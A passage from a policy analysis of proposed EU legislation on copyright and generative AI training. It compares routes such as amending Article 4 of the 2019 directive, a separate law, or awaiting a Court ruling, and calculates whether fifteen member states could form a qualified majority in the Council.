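| Amendment of Article 4 | A narrower exception, a clearer opt-out or a payment | National law around the end of 2031, at the 2019 directive's pace | The Commission does not expect to reopen the directive |
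| Separate law for generative AI | Payment, disclosure, a presumption of use | The same, or about two years sooner as a regulation | Has to define how it relates to Article 4 |
| Waiting for the Court | A binding interpretation, including for past training | About May 2027, or years later if the questions are inadmissible | Cannot create new payment schemes |

If the Commission publishes a bill in the first quarter of 2027, it will probably have to write the text before the Court rules. It could draft rules that work under either reading of Article 4. A levy on AI services is easier to draft this way than a payment for copying under the exception, because the levy would not depend on whether the exception covers training.

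### Whether fifteen states could pass a law

The Council adopts copyright laws by qualified majority, which requires the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. With 27 member states, at least fifteen must vote in favour, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If only the fifteen signatories supported a bill, even the smallest of them could block it by withdrawing its support.

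Whether fifteen states pass the population test depends on which states they are. By rounded Eurostat figures for January 2025, the six that Hesse and Schlinger name (Germany, France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Austria) have about 265 million of the EU's 450 million people. The table adds different sets of nine states to these six.

| Supporters | States | Population | Share of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
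| The six named signatories | 6 | 265 million | 58.8% |
| The six and the nine smallest other states | 15 | 285 million | 63.2% |
| The six, the five other states from the May note, and the four smallest of the rest | 15 | 299 million | 66.4% |
| The six and the nine largest other states | 15 | 413 million | 91.8% |
| **Needed** | **15** | **293 million** | **65%** |

The fifteen signatories probably meet the threshold, unless almost all the unnamed ones are very small states. If Estonia, Greece, Portugal, Slovenia and Slovakia signed again in November, the group meets it whichever four states make up the rest, though perhaps by less than two percentage points.

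Under the population rule, opponents can block a bill if they include at least four states that together have more than 35% of the EU's people. In the third row of the table, the twelve states outside the group have 33.6%, so they could block a bill this way only if a signatory changed sides.

France matters most here because it has 15% of the population and its support came late. Burnod (2026) reported in *IA et droit d'auteur* on 19 November that twelve states were expected to make the request the next day, and that rights holders were still pressing President Macron, the prime minister and the culture minister to support it. If Italy, the largest state not named as a signatory, replaced France in the group in the third row, the supporters would have 64.3% of the population and would still need another state.

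The thirteen states behind the December call are two short of a qualified majority, so they cannot pass a payment right alone, but they could block a bill that leaves it out, since only fourteen states would be left to vote for it. This gives them some influence over the Commission's draft if they care enough about payment to risk having no law.

Signing a request for a bill does not commit a government to vote for its text. The November request, as reported, is compatible with licences, levies and a better opt-out, and the Commission would have to choose between them in its proposal. The Council could not easily change that choice, because it generally needs unanimity to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes.

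Different ministers may also handle the bill. The Danish presidency's 2025 paper on AI licensing came through the Council's competitiveness branch, not the culture branch that received the May note. Poland and the Netherlands both voted against the copyright directive in 2019. Their support in November suggests they now want stronger copyright rules, but they could still object to what a new law would cost their technology companies.

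Government positions have moved quickly, however. After the Council's 2024 survey of member states, Mondaq's *EU policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative artificial intelligence and copyright* found no immediate call for new legislation. Two years later, more than half of the member states were asking for new legislation, before the Commission had proposed a text.
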